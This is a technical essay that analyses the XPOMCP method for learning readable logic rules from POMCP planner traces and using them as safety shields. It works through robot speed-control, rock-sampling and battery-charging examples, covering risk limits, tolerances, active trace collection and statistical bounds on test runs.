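So if the sensor is the robot's only source of information, the p₂ condition does no damage at c = 90. But it may not be the only source. Mazzi reports a belief of (0.895, 0.102, 0.003) from what appears to be the twelfth stretch of a segment, on a slightly altered map. Twelve readings cannot produce that belief from equal odds. Six of each kind, for example, would give a similar p₀ but a p₂ of 0.012, four times as high. Perhaps the robot also learns from the elapsed time, which it can observe, or starts from unequal odds. Either way, it might need fewer than 33 readings.

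### What the tolerance lets through

The shield again has a tolerance of 0.10. For the rule at c = 90, this loosens the limit on p₂ from 0.011 to about 0.060 and the limit on p₀ from 0.910 to about 0.81. The group meant the tolerance to let slight breaches through, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 use of "always".

The trace at c = 90 contains 3,500 decisions, and 33 of them broke the fitted rule. Mazzi and colleagues print eight of these 33, all cases where the robot drove fast. The table adds the risk of each one. It also gives recomputed distances, because the published ones match those in Mazzi's thesis, where the rule had a slightly different p₂ threshold and an extra condition.

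| Belief (p₀, p₁, p₂) | Distance from the rule | Risk of driving fast | Shield with a tolerance of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.335, 0.331, 0.334 | 0.36 | 12.9% | blocks |
| 0.261, 0.461, 0.278 | 0.32 | 12.8% | blocks |
| 0.671, 0.198, 0.131 | 0.19 | 7.3% | blocks |
| 0.678, 0.228, 0.094 | 0.15 | 6.8% | blocks |
| 0.775, 0.196, 0.029 | 0.05 | 5.05% | allows |
| 0.832, 0.127, 0.041 | 0.07 | 4.8% | allows |
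| 0.853, 0.126, 0.021 | 0.03 | 4.3% | allows |
| 0.826, 0.160, 0.014 | 0.01 | 4.4% | allows |

The shield does well here. It would stop the four clearly reckless moves, including two in which the robot knew almost nothing about the segment. The fifth belief gets through with a risk of 5.05%, just over the limit. It matters mainly because the planner really held it, and it disproves the claim that the shield always keeps the risk within the limit.

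The rule at c = 50 is much worse. Its p₂ threshold is already 0.070, and the tolerance raises it to about 0.158. Suppose again that the robot enters a segment with equal odds and first reads "no obstacle". Its belief becomes (0.615, 0.231, 0.154). That belief breaks the rule by a distance of 0.096, so the shield should let the robot drive fast after a single reading, at a risk of 8.1%.

The rule also breaks the 5% limit without the tolerance. Five readings of "no obstacle" and seven of "obstacle" give (0.644, 0.287, 0.069), which satisfies p₂ ≤ 0.070, but the risk is 6.7%. In a clear segment, about one in seven series of twelve readings would have this mix.

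### Limiting the risk itself

The most direct repair is to compute the risk of the current belief and test that:

- drive fast only if 0.028·p₀ + 0.11·p₁ + 0.25·p₂ < 0.05.

This rule is as short as the fitted one, and it cannot allow a belief whose computed risk is 5% or more, as long as the shield applies it without a tolerance. An expert who still wants to learn from the planner's behaviour could write "drive fast if and only if the risk is at most x, where x < 0.05" and let the solver find x from the trace. The limit would then apply to every belief, but only for one move at a time, so small risks would still add up over a run.

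The direct test also sorts the eight recorded beliefs better. It blocks the five with a risk above 5% and allows the other three. Those three all break the fitted rule, so the shield needs its tolerance to allow them. It may need a tolerance largely because the template describes risk indirectly.

A second gap would remain, because the template covers only fast moves. Mazzi and colleagues require in their example that the risk of colliding "should never be higher than 5%", which sounds like a limit at every speed. At medium speed the risk is 0.056·p₁ + 0.14·p₂, which comes to 6.5% if the robot's belief gives the three difficulties equal probability. When the shield stops such a robot from driving fast, POMCP can still choose medium speed and exceed the limit.

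The planner does choose medium speed in such cases. It did so three times in a small trace that Mazzi analyses in his thesis, each time with beliefs very close to equal odds. He says that anyone who finds this risk unacceptable should change the planner's design, for instance by giving it more particles. Extending the 5% limit to medium speed would also prevent it.

### Returns with and without the shield

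The group tested the shield as in the tiger problem, but with 100 runs for each value of c. The failures in the table come from the paper's analysis of the unshielded traces.

| c | Failed runs out of 100, no shield | Average return, no shield | Average return, with shield | Times the shield changed the decision | Significant at 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 0 | 24.716 | 26.045 | 7 | yes |
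| 90 | 1 | 18.030 | 22.680 | 12 | yes |
| 70 | 9 | 4.943 | 8.970 | 51 | yes |
| 50 | 31 | 0.692 | 1.638 | 171 | no |

The average return rose in all four cases, including the first row, where c was correct. Mazzi and colleagues say the shield helped there because even a well-tuned POMCP occasionally misjudges the risk of a fast move.

At c = 50, the return more than doubled, but from such a low base that the gain was less than one point and, because returns varied widely between runs, not statistically significant. The faulty planner also made many of its mistakes at slow and medium speed, such as driving slowly along a clear segment, and the shield has no rule for those speeds.

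The shield removed some of the worst decisions, but planners with a wrong c still earned less with it than the 24.7 that the correct planner earned without it. At c = 70, the shielded robot earned 9.0.

These results are weaker evidence for risk-aware rules than they seem. Every return and intervention count matches the table that Mazzi and colleagues published in 2021. The 2021 template had a third condition and no risk limit, and it required x₁ to be at least 0.9. The 2023 rule for c = 50 has x₁ = 0.828, so it cannot be the rule from 2021. Two different shields are very unlikely to intervene exactly 171 times each and produce the same returns to three decimal places. The 2023 paper seems to have reused the old results, in which case nobody has published a test of the risk-aware shield on this robot.

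The size of the gains is puzzling too. At c = 90, twelve interventions raised the total return over 100 runs by 465, or about 39 each. But even in a segment that is certain to be heavily obstructed, a fast move has a 25% chance of losing 100, so preventing that move should save at most 25 on average. At c = 103, no unshielded run failed. If the two tables describe the same runs, the shield had no crash to prevent, and slowing down would only have reduced the return. Some of the improvement is probably luck, because once the shield changes one decision, the rest of the run can draw different random numbers, and a few more or fewer collisions noticeably change the average.

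The printed collision table may also differ from the one the simulator used. In a segment that is certainly clear, driving fast earns 1 more per metre than driving at medium speed, but the 2.8% chance of a collision lowers the expected reward by 2.8. No stretch is longer than 1.4 metres, so the gain is at most 1.4, and an optimal planner would never drive fast. Yet the planner with the correct c drove fast in segments it estimated to be clear, and none of its runs failed. Either it was further from optimal than the group assumed, or the simulator used lower collision probabilities than the printed ones. In the second case, all the risks computed above are wrong by an unknown amount, and so is the 5% limit in the rule.

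### Whether people catch mistakes in readable rules

Finding the gap in the 5% limit took only a few lines of arithmetic, because the rule, the limit and the risk formula are all short and published. Nobody could have found a comparable gap by reading POMCP's search trees. This supports the case for readable rules, but the people who wrote the rule read the same lines and mistook an "or" for an "and". An engineer checking a dozen such rules before a deployment could make the same kind of mistake.

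In one example, Mazzi's first rule for fast driving failed to explain 6 of the 370 decisions in a trace. Three of the six came from the same unusually short stretch, where the robot went slowly although it was almost sure that the segment was clear. The reward depends on length, so driving fast there gained little. He excluded that stretch and added a condition to the rule, which left two decisions unexplained. He then wrote a rule for slow driving, which led him to the medium-speed moves at nearly equal odds. He learned as much about the planner from the exceptions as from the rule, and he concludes that an explanation should always include the cases where it fails.

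The only reader here had also designed the method. Mazzi's thesis calls the rules "easy to read for a human expert" but reports no study of other people reading them. This is normal in the field. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 claiming that rules in temporal logic, a notation for conditions over time, are interpretable. They found 25, and none had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors.

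Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups that work with formal logic. Each person saw 30 scenarios from a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with a written specification that the blue team's plans had to satisfy. Participants judged whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win the game for blue, whether it allowed a plan with which blue could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. They earned money for each correct answer, and the best performer received a bonus.

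On average they got 45% right. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time could have expected to get about 50% right. People tended to answer "valid", so they were right more often than not when the specification was valid, but wrong much more often than not when it allowed blue to lose. This pattern is especially bad for a safety check because the specifications people wrongly approved were the dangerous ones.

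Accuracy did not differ significantly whether participants saw a specification as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree, although they preferred the text. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the correlation was weak. The 13 who rated themselves familiar with the subject were very confident, as much in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Approval from such an expert would therefore be weak evidence that a rule is safe.

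Siu and colleagues suggest that participants stopped once they found one winning plan, instead of considering every plan that the specification allowed. The 5% limit went wrong in much the same way, because the requirement checks that the risk is acceptable under one belief that the rule allows, but not under all the others.

The experiment tests the Verona rules only indirectly. Its specifications described whole sequences of moves, which are harder to think about than two thresholds on a belief. Most participants had no relevant training, and a wrong answer cost them less than a dollar. But the length and nesting of a specification had no significant effect on accuracy, so people may not check short rules reliably either. The study shows that people check such rules badly, but it had no group that worked without a readable specification, and people might do even worse with a black box.

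*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) made that comparison on a different task, in which people predicted the demand for bicycles with the help of a statistical model. Some could see how the model used each piece of information, while the others had a black box. Mean error was 108.75 with the transparent model and 115.90 with the black box, a difference of about 6% that was not statistically significant. Control over the prediction made a clearer difference. Mean error was 128.3 for participants who could not change the model's prediction, 109.5 for those who could adjust it by up to 50, and 100.0 for those who could use it freely.

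The result mildly favours transparency, since errors were lower with the transparent model at every level of control. But *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* measures how well people predict with a model's help. Someone can predict well on average and still miss the rare case in which the model is badly wrong, which is what checking a shield is meant to catch.

Improving the tools may help more than improving the readers' skill. Siu and colleagues propose showing people examples of the behaviour that a specification permits, next to the specification. For the robot, the most useful example would be the riskiest belief that the rule allows. Z3, the solver already used to fill in the blanks, can also search for a belief that satisfies the finished rule and has a risk above 5%. For the rule at c = 90, it would find one such as (0, 0.989, 0.011), and the expert would see immediately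 that the rule lets the robot drive fast through a segment that, according to its belief, is certainly obstructed.

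## Rock sampling and battery charging: rules learned from a weak planner

The speed-control rule went wrong because the expert's template did not match the expert's own limit. A rule can also go wrong because of the planner. The solver fills in the template's blanks to explain as many recorded decisions as it can, so a planner that takes too many risks may produce a rule that allows them. In the tiger problem, probably only the expert's requirement prevented this. In a third problem, rock sampling, the Verona group fitted the same template with and without such a requirement, so the results can be compared directly.

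### When to pick up a rock

A robot moves around an 11 by 11 grid that contains 11 rocks. It knows where the rocks are, but not which ones are valuable. With 2,048 combinations of good and bad rocks and 121 positions for the robot, the problem has 247,808 states. At each step the robot can move one cell, check any rock with a noisy sensor, or sample the rock in its own cell. A valuable rock earns 10, each move costs 1, and leaving the grid on the east side earns 10 and ends the run. Checks are free, except that they take a step, and a reward that comes one step later counts for only 95% as much. In his thesis, Mazzi gives the probability that a check is correct as

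½ · (1 + 2^(−d/α))

where d is the distance to the rock and α is the sensor's efficiency. From far away a check is little better than a coin toss. At distance zero it is always right.

The published sources give different penalties for sampling a worthless rock. The 2023 journal paper gives −100, the thesis gives both −100 and −10, and *Learning Logic Specifications for Policy Guidance in POMDPs* (Meli, Castellini and Farinelli, 2024) gives −10. The −10 figure fits the results much better. With a penalty of −100, sampling would have a positive expected reward only when the planner was more than 91% confident that the rock was valuable, but the most careful planner in the experiments sampled at about 84% confidence.

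With a penalty of 10, sampling a rock that is valuable with probability p earns 20p − 10 on average, which is positive whenever p is above one half. At p = 0.62, sampling immediately still earns 2.4 on average, but a robot standing on the rock can earn 0.95 × 10 × 0.62, or about 5.9, by checking first and sampling only if the rock is good. By this calculation, skipping the check makes sense only when the robot is more than about 95% sure, or somewhat less if large rewards are still to come, because the check delays those too.

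### The same template with and without a floor

The template has a single blank, u:

- sample if and only if the robot is at a rock it has not yet collected, and the probability that the rock is valuable is at least u.

The group weakened the planner by reducing the number of particles, which is also the number of futures POMCP simulates for each decision. A wrong exploration constant would have had little effect here, because the program already steers the search towards promising actions. The smallest setting, 2,048 particles, is just enough to represent each combination of rocks once.

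Mazzi let the solver choose the threshold u freely. In the 2023 paper, Mazzi and colleagues added the hard requirement u ≥ 0.8. In the table, a "low-confidence sample" is one the planner took at a probability below the fitted u.

| Particles | u without a floor | Low-confidence samples | u with a floor of 0.8 | Low-confidence samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262,144 | 0.835 | 0 | 0.835 | 0 |
| 131,072 | 0.818 | 0 | 0.818 | 0 |
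| 65,536 | 0.827 | 0 | 0.827 | 0 |
| 32,768 | 0.790 | 0 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 16,384 | 0.797 | 5 | 0.801 | 15 |
| 8,192 | 0.708 | 7 | 0.800 | 35 |
| 4,096 | 0.620 | 58 | 0.800 | 135 |
| 2,048 | 0.627 | 70 | 0.801 | 237 |

Without the floor, the threshold falls as the planner gets worse. This is because the solver only minimises the number of unexplained decisions, and a doubtful sample counts no more than an unnecessary check. At 4,096 particles, a threshold of 0.80 leaves 135 samples unexplained. Lowering it to 0.620 leaves only 58 samples and 5 needless checks, so the solver prefers the lower figure. If both fits used the same trace, 77 samples at probabilities between 0.62 and 0.80 have become normal behaviour according to the rule. (The traces may differ slightly. At 32,768 particles, the fit without a floor left eight exceptions and the fit with one left seven, although removing a requirement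 cannot make the best fit worse.)

With the expert's minimum in place, the threshold stays at 0.80 in all the weak settings. That value comes from the expert rather than the trace, so an engineer could have written 0.8 into the rule and skipped the fitting. In the tiger problem, by contrast, fitting to the trace raised the threshold above the expert's minimum.

Mazzi and colleagues do not explain why they chose 0.8 as the floor. It is close to the thresholds for planners with many particles, so they may have based it on what they had learned from better planners. An engineer could do this openly by fitting a rule to recorded runs of a slow, more accurate planner and using it to shield a fast, less accurate one. Mazzi does this in a later chapter of his thesis, where a rule fitted to a planner running 32,768 simulations per decision shields one running only 8,192.

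The shield's tolerance makes the difference between the two rules more serious. By the formula from the tiger problem, a tolerance of 0.10 lowers a threshold of 0.80 to about 0.68 and a threshold of 0.620 to about 0.48. With the lower threshold, the shield could let the robot sample a rock that is more likely to be worthless than valuable. The shield may be stricter in practice, because it compares the robot's belief with 1,000 randomly drawn beliefs. If those cover all 2,048 combinations of rocks, few will be close to the robot's own.

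### Fewer bad samples, and some good rocks left behind

The group tested the shield only in the four weakest settings, because the planner took no low-confidence samples in the other settings. Each figure is an average over 100 runs.

| Particles | Average return, no shield | Average return, with shield | Blocked actions, thesis | Blocked actions, 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 13.01 | 13.14 | 5 | 15 |
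| 8,192 | 12.32 | 12.39 | 7 | 35 |
| 4,096 | 10.21 | 11.98 | 52 | 135 |
| 2,048 | 8.83 | 10.25 | 65 | 237 |

The gains in the last two rows, about 17% and 16%, are statistically significant, while the gains in the first two rows are too small to matter. Mazzi and colleagues note that the shielded planner with 2,048 particles did about as well as the unshielded one with 4,096, and took 2.4 seconds instead of 4.1. A robot with a small computer might therefore use a shield instead of a longer search.

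These returns cannot show what the floor added. The thesis and the journal paper report the same returns in all four settings, although the rules differ and the second shield supposedly blocked two to five times as many actions. At 4,096 particles, the two shields' thresholds are 0.620 and 0.800, so identical average returns would be unlikely. In all four rows, the later counts of blocked actions also exactly match the number of low-confidence samples in the unshielded traces, which would be very unlikely in new runs. The group probably took the new counts from the old traces and never reran the test with the floor in place.

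Mazzi also found that the shield eliminated the unsafe sampling, but the robot then "simply ignores some potentially valuable rocks". Planners with more particles made extra checks in the same situation. The shield cannot make the weak planner do this, because it leaves the choice among the remaining actions to the same weak search. Although the rule contains the words "if and only if", the shield only stops the robot from sampling doubtful rocks and does not make it sample good ones.

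The planner's program may be part of the cause. After a certain number of checks on a rock, it no longer favours checking that rock again, even if the robot made those checks from far away. The robot may therefore reach the rock, find sampling blocked and move on, when one more check from there would show whether the rock is worth sampling.

If the shield stops the robot from sampling a rock that is valuable with probability 0.7, the robot forgoes an average reward of 4. A block therefore raises the return only if the robot then does something better, or if the rock was probably worthless. Since the average return rose, one or the other must have happened fairly often. Mazzi suggests writing further rules for situations in which the robot gives up too early, which would require the expert to write more templates.

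### How far the battery will last

In the battery problem, the expert has to think several steps ahead. A robot follows a path of 35 segments and has a battery of 10 units. Each segment uses one unit with probability 0.8 and none otherwise. The robot can check the battery level, but the reading is wrong one time in ten, equally often too high and too low. Charging stations stand three to six segments apart. The reward is −5 for a recharge, 100 for reaching the goal, and −100 for running out of power away from a station, which also ends the run.

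Suppose the robot is at a charging station and the next one is three segments away. It can arrive there with an empty battery because it can recharge at once, so it gets stranded only if the battery runs out on one of the first two segments.

- With one unit left, it succeeds only if neither of the first two segments uses power. The probability is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.
- With two units left, it succeeds unless the first two segments both use power. The probability is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36.
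- With three or more units left, it always succeeds.

If bᵢ is the robot's probability that the battery holds i units, its chance of reaching the next station is

success = 0.04·b₁ + 0.36·b₂ + b₃ + b₄ + … + b₁₀

and the rule template is:

- recharge if and only if the robot is at a station and success < u.

Mazzi and colleagues loosely describe the second case as at least one segment not using power. Over all three segments, that would have a probability of 0.488. Their figure of 0.36 is correct because a robot that is empty after two segments never reaches the third. Longer gaps between stations need longer formulas of the same kind. For example, if the next station is six segments away, five units are enough with probability 0.67 and four with probability 0.26.

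The planner was well tuned at c = 60 and badly tuned at 20 and 5. The table shows the fitted thresholds and the effect of the shield, again over 100 runs per setting.

| c | Fitted u | Failed runs, no shield | Average return, no shield | Average return, with shield | Times the shield changed the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.9897 | 0 | 46.79 | 48.82 | 6 |
| 20 | 0.9899 | 1 | 34.49 | 43.04 | 22 |
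| 5 | 0.9897 | 11 | 30.29 | 42.52 | 155 |

A threshold of 0.99 is so strict that a robot at a station three segments from the next must recharge as soon as it estimates a 1.6% chance of having only two units of charge left.

The threshold hardly changes between settings, even though the worst planner ran out of power in 11 runs and this template has no floor under u. Mazzi and colleagues take this as evidence that their method can find a good rule in the traces of a badly tuned planner. It can, but the result depends on what kind of mistakes the planner makes. The solver settles on 0.99 instead of a lower value only if the planner recharged at least as often as it moved on when the chance of success was between those two values, and even at c = 5 it evidently did. Many of its mistakes were also overcautious. Of the 322 decisions that broke the rule at this setting, 122 came from recharging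 two or more times at the same station, which wastes money but doesn't cause the planner to run out of power.

In rock sampling, the weak planner's most common mistake was the dangerous one, and it lowered the rule's threshold. An engineer fitting a rule to an unfamiliar planner would not know beforehand whether its most common mistake was dangerous. Setting a minimum value for u would have done no harm in the battery problem, and would have protected the rule if the planner had erred in the other direction.

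The shield procedure, as published, cannot force the robot to recharge when the chance of success is too low, although Mazzi and colleagues write that the shield does this. The procedure removes an action only when that action's own rule fails, and moving has no rule, so the robot may always drive on. A shield built this way would only prevent needless recharges. The program they ran presumably also blocks moving. A different template could have expressed that restriction directly, as a rule that the robot may leave a station only if the chance of success is at least u.

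With the shield, the badly tuned planners recovered roughly 70 to 75% of the return they had lost to bad tuning. Avoided breakdowns cannot explain all of this gain. At c = 20, the total return over 100 runs rose by 855, but only one unshielded run had failed, and turning a failure into a success adds at most 200. Preventing a needless recharge saves 5, and the shield intervened only 22 times. Runs at this setting averaged 1.13 seconds with the shield and 1.55 without it, so some of the gain may come from the robot wasting fewer steps on its way to the goal. The group did not publish the number of shielded runs that ended with an empty battery, which would be the most direct measure of safety.

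### Rules that cannot refer to the future

The expert had to work out 0.04 and 0.36 by hand because the rule language has no operators for time. A template can refer to earlier steps of the run, as the rock-sampling template does to check whether the robot has already collected a rock. It cannot contain a condition about the future, such as "the robot will reach a station before the battery is empty". The expert has to turn that condition into formulas about the present belief, one for each distance.

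A short formula about the battery level is enough for the battery problem because the robot only drives forward between stations and the battery drains at a known rate. If the robot could choose between routes, its chance of reaching a station would depend on its later choices, which depend on what it observes on the way, and such a formula would no longer be enough.

Mazzi and colleagues already recognised this limit in their 2021 paper on shielding, which listed temporal logic as future work. Mazzi gives the example of a robot that should arrive before a deadline and therefore move fast when it can, which concerns beliefs the robot does not hold yet. He explains that the extension is difficult because the fitting method copes with a poor planner by letting some individual decisions break a rule. A condition like "eventually reach a station" applies to the whole run, and it is unclear what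 it would mean to break it slightly.

Veronese, Meli and Farinelli (2025), in *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time*, later added time in a more limited way. Their rules state when an action should begin and how long it should continue. In rock sampling, for example, the robot starts moving south when some rock in that direction has more than a 60% chance of being valuable, and continues as long as that remains true. Such rules shorten the planner's search, but they place no condition on where an action leads.

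### How much depends on the expert

In both problems, an expert supplied the safest part of the rule: the floor of 0.8 for the rocks and the look-ahead for the battery. Mazzi and colleagues acknowledge that experts may not know the right template, that the approach is "prone to bias", and that it does not work in problems whose structure nobody knows in advance.

A biased template can go unnoticed. If the expert had set the floor for rock sampling at 0.6, the solver would have returned the same thresholds as with no floor. The lowest of these, 0.620, would have satisfied the requirement, so there would have been no sign in the output that the floor was too low.

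In reply, Mazzi and colleagues argue that templates also let people question the policy. An expert writes down a guess about how the planner behaves, and the exceptions show where the guess is wrong. If someone mistakenly wrote that the speed-control robot should drive fast only in cluttered segments, the method would report many violations, the worst being fast moves through segments that were almost certainly clear. The rock-sampling table is useful in the same way, because it shows that hasty sampling starts below 32,768 particles. An engineer could then give the planner more particles and might not need a shield.

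This works best when either the planner or the template is known to be good. The count of 237 exceptions at 2,048 particles is not enough to tell whether the robot was reckless or the expert too strict. Checking the rewards answers that question here, but a real problem may not have such an easy check.

The answers can also mislead. Mazzi used a second template to test whether the robot ever moves north or south only to get a better reading of a rock. The rule allowed such a move only if some uncollected rock in that direction was already likely to be valuable, and he found no exceptions at any particle count. He concluded that moving closer for a better check is "never worth it". But the program's method for favouring checks ignores distance, so the robot may never have tested closer checks properly. The template also requires only that a promising rock lies in the direction of the move,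 so a move can satisfy it even if the robot isn't heading for that rock. The trace is therefore much stronger evidence of what this planner does than of what a robot should do.

The group's later work relies less on the expert. Mazzi, Meli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Logic Specifications for Soft Policy Guidance in POMCP*, return to rock sampling and battery charging, and call it "unrealistic" to expect users to supply accurate rules in complex problems. Their method learns the rules without a template, but it needs a better planner than the shield did, because it learns only from "good" traces, in which a nearly optimal planner completed the task with a high return.

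Meli and colleagues also stopped using the rules to block actions. The learned rules only suggest actions to POMCP, which can still choose others. The team prefers this to hard constraints because it limits the damage from a bad rule. But it also gives up the main benefit of a shield, because POMCP can still take a reckless action that clearly breaks a rule.

Veronese and colleagues learned a rule from a version of PacMan in which eating a food pellet earns 1 point and being eaten by a ghost loses 100. They kept only the runs with above-average returns. The resulting rule was to move in a direction where the probability of food is above 40% and the probability of a ghost is below 80%. This does little harm as a suggestion, because the planner still simulates the move before making it. As a shield, the same rule would let the agent move towards a ghost that it was 79% sure was there.

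## How many runs a learned rule needs, and what they leave unseen

Even with a careful planner and a suitable template, a trace does not fully determine the rule. It records the planner's decisions only at the beliefs the planner reached, so all thresholds between the same two neighbouring beliefs fit those decisions equally well.

In the warehouse aisle, for example, one "no obstacle" report raises the probability of a clear aisle from 0.50 to 0.78, and a second raises it to 0.92. Suppose that in five recorded runs the robot drove slowly at 0.50 and 0.78, and fast at 0.92 and above. The template is "drive fast if and only if the probability of a clear aisle is at least x". Any x above 0.78 and up to 0.92 fits every decision, so a robot that switches to fast driving at 0.80 would have made the same decisions in these runs as one that switches at 0.90.

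### Strict and loose rules

In his thesis, Mazzi describes this range by its two ends. The strict rule sets the blanks as close as possible to the beliefs at which the planner took the action, which in the aisle gives x = 0.92. The loose rule sets them as far away as possible without including beliefs at which the planner did something else, so x is just above 0.78. The gap between these values, here 0.14, is the uncertainty interval. If no rule explains every decision, both the strict and loose rules must still leave as few decisions unexplained as possible.

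Ordinary XPOMCP returns the strict rule, which is the cautious choice for a shield. A threshold that is slightly too strict only blocks some moves the planner would normally make, while a loose threshold allows moves that nobody has seen it make. However, the shield's tolerance removes much of this caution. With the usual tolerance of 0.10, a threshold of 0.92 lets through beliefs down to about 0.83, so the shield would accept almost two-thirds of an interval about which the trace contains no information.

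### How Active XPOMCP narrows the interval

Active XPOMCP, which the Verona group published in 2022, collects extra runs chosen to shrink the interval:

1. Run the planner five times from the initial belief and record the trace.
2. Fit the strict rule and the loose rule.
3. Simulate another run. After each action, work out the belief that each possible observation would lead to. If one of these beliefs satisfies the loose rule but not the strict one, give the planner that observation instead of the one the simulator drew.
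4. Add the run to the trace and fit both rules again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the interval for every blank is narrower than a set width, which was 0.02 in the speed-control study. Then return the strict rule.

(The pseudocode in the thesis has the stopping test the wrong way round, but the text describes it correctly.)

The planner still chooses all its own actions, and the program changes only the planner's observations. The program uses only observations that are possible at that point, so the robot could actually reach every belief in the trace. This keeps the search manageable, because the robot can reach only a small part of the space of possible beliefs.

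Suppose the robot in the aisle has just reached a belief of 0.92, and the simulator draws a third "no obstacle" report. That would raise the belief to 0.98, where the robot's behaviour is already recorded. An "obstacle" report would lower it to 0.82, inside the interval, so the program substitutes that report. If the robot then slows down, the loose threshold rises to just above 0.82. A "no obstacle" report followed by another "obstacle" report takes the belief to 0.86. If the robot drives fast there, the strict threshold falls to 0.86. This one steered run has then cut the interval's width from 0.14 to 0.04.

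The program looks only one observation ahead, so it can miss beliefs that take more observations to reach. In the aisle, the shortest route to a belief between 0.82 and 0.86 takes twelve readings, six of each kind, and the robot would get there only by chance. In some problems the interval cannot close. With exact beliefs, the tiger problem has no beliefs between 0.85 and 0.970, so its interval would never shrink to 0.02. Mazzi left the tiger problem out of these tests because it was too easy for the active method to offer any advantage.

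### Ten runs instead of thirty-five

Mazzi and colleagues tested the method on the speed-control robot in 2022, using a template with four blanks:

- drive fast if and only if p₀ ≥ x₁, or p₂ ≤ x₂, or both p₀ ≥ x₃ and p₁ ≥ x₄.

(The printed formula has p₁ in the second condition, but the explanation below it refers to heavy obstruction, which is p₂.) They fitted rules to between 5 and 65 runs, in steps of 5, with and without steering, and repeated this ten times with different random seeds.

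Steering produced better rules from far fewer runs. The shielded robot reached its best return with a rule learned from 10 steered runs, compared with 35 ordinary ones. The rules' agreement with the planner peaked at an F1 score of 0.79 with steering and 0.71 without. At least 60 ordinary runs were needed to match the agreement from 10 steered ones.

The difference was largest for x₃ and x₄, which describe a combination of beliefs that the robot seldom holds. If a situation comes up in one run out of twenty, for example, there is a 60% chance that it never appears in 10 ordinary runs. That chance falls to 17% with 35 runs and 5% with 60.

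With 10 to 30 runs, the steered rules gave returns up to 264% higher than the ordinary ones. That percentage means little without the baseline return, since returns in this problem can be close to zero. The ten repetitions covered only the interval and the F1 score. Neither the paper nor the thesis mentions repeating the test of returns, so the comparison of 10 runs with 35 is less certain than it looks. The number of runs also leaves out some of the computation, because Active XPOMCP tries every possible observation after each action and fits two rules after each run.

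The best rule had an F1 score of 0.79. If its only errors were predicting a fast move when the robot went slower, the robot drove fast in only about 65% of the steps where the rule predicted it. Mazzi suggests that a more complex template could raise the score but would probably not improve the shield, which already blocks dangerous decisions.

Whether he is right depends on why the robot slowed down. If it slowed down because the stretch was very short, driving fast would gain little and allowing it would do little harm. But the planner may sometimes have found a risk that the template ignores, and the shield would then let a weaker planner drive fast in the same situation. The shielded planner in these tests was weaker because it ran 8,192 simulations per decision, compared with the 32,768 used to learn the rules.

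The gains in rock sampling, where the template has a single blank, were smaller. Steering made the interval narrower than ordinary traces did, by 0.086 after 10 runs and 0.098 after 15. The steered rule raised the shielded planner's average return by 4.5% after 10 runs and 1.7% after 15. After 20 runs there was no difference, because the ordinary trace had also produced a good rule by then.

A narrow interval shows only that the trace leaves little doubt about the values of the blanks. Mazzi warns that convergence does not rule out "unexpected behaviours in unrelated scenarios not described by the rule". For instance, the speed-control rule depends only on the robot's belief about the current segment, but the planner also considers the segments ahead. Mazzi suggests that a full observation model, which POMCP does not need, would let a program search for important unexplored beliefs and prove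 that the rule had missed none, but he leaves this to future work.

The active method also cannot assess the risk of an action, as Mazzi and colleagues noted in 2023. Their risk-aware rules still depend on traces recorded beforehand.

### What a clean record proves

The number of runs also limits what a test of the finished shield can show. Suppose a shielded robot completes n independent runs without a single violation of some safety requirement. If the true share of runs with a violation is q, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

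q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n.

| Runs without a violation | 95% upper bound on the share of runs with one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 35 | 8.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The Verona group usually tested each setting with 100 runs. If one planner completes 100 runs without a failure and another fails once, the upper bounds on their failure rates are 3.0% and 4.7%, so these counts alone are not enough to tell which planner fails more often.

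Larger tests would have been feasible. A simulated speed-control run takes about ten seconds, so 2,995 of them would take about eight and a half hours. The same number of runs on a physical robot would take far longer.

A similar calculation gives the number of beliefs needed to fit a single threshold. It assumes that the planner always follows an exact threshold and that the trace contains independent samples of the beliefs the robot will meet in use. If at least one recorded belief falls within the 5% of these beliefs that lie just above the true threshold, the strict threshold does too, and the rule disagrees with the planner on at most 5% of beliefs.

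The probability that n sampled beliefs all miss the band is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. So 59 beliefs give 95% confidence that the error is at most 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% at the same confidence takes 299 beliefs. A trace of 100 speed-control runs contains 3,500 decisions, which seems more than enough.

### Why the bounds do not transfer directly

The 3,500 decisions are not independent. Each run has only eight segments, and successive beliefs within a segment depend on many of the same sensor readings, so one misleading reading can distort every later belief in that segment. If the decisions were independent, 3,500 without a violation would give an upper bound of 0.09% on the violation rate per decision. Counting whole runs is safer, but supports only the bound of 3% per run.

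POMCP also does not follow an exact threshold. Its simulations are random, so at the same belief it may drive fast on one occasion and slowly on another, especially when the two actions are about equally good. Active XPOMCP selects these beliefs, and noisy decisions require more data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that holds for any true rate, gives 738 as the number of independent beliefs needed to measure how often a fixed rule disagrees with the planner to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. But more data cannot correct a planner that mostly errs in one direction, as the thresholds learned from weak rock-sampling planners showed.

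Steered runs make the sampling problem worse. At a belief of 0.92, the robot in the aisle would get an "obstacle" report about a third of the time, but Active XPOMCP supplies one whenever the report would move the belief into the interval. Such runs help to locate a threshold, but they don't show how often the robot would violate a rule in normal use, so an engineer who fits a rule to them should test it on ordinary runs. Steering may also affect the fit, because the solver weights every decision equally, however rare the situation would normally be.

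The shield also changes which beliefs occur. In the tiger trace at c = 40, the planner opened a door too early 637 times in 1,000 runs. If each run ends when the agent opens a door, at most 363 runs can have reached the belief of 0.970 at which opening is right. With the shield, almost every run reaches that belief, because the agent has to keep listening until it does. The change was harmless here because the fitted rule was right at 0.970.

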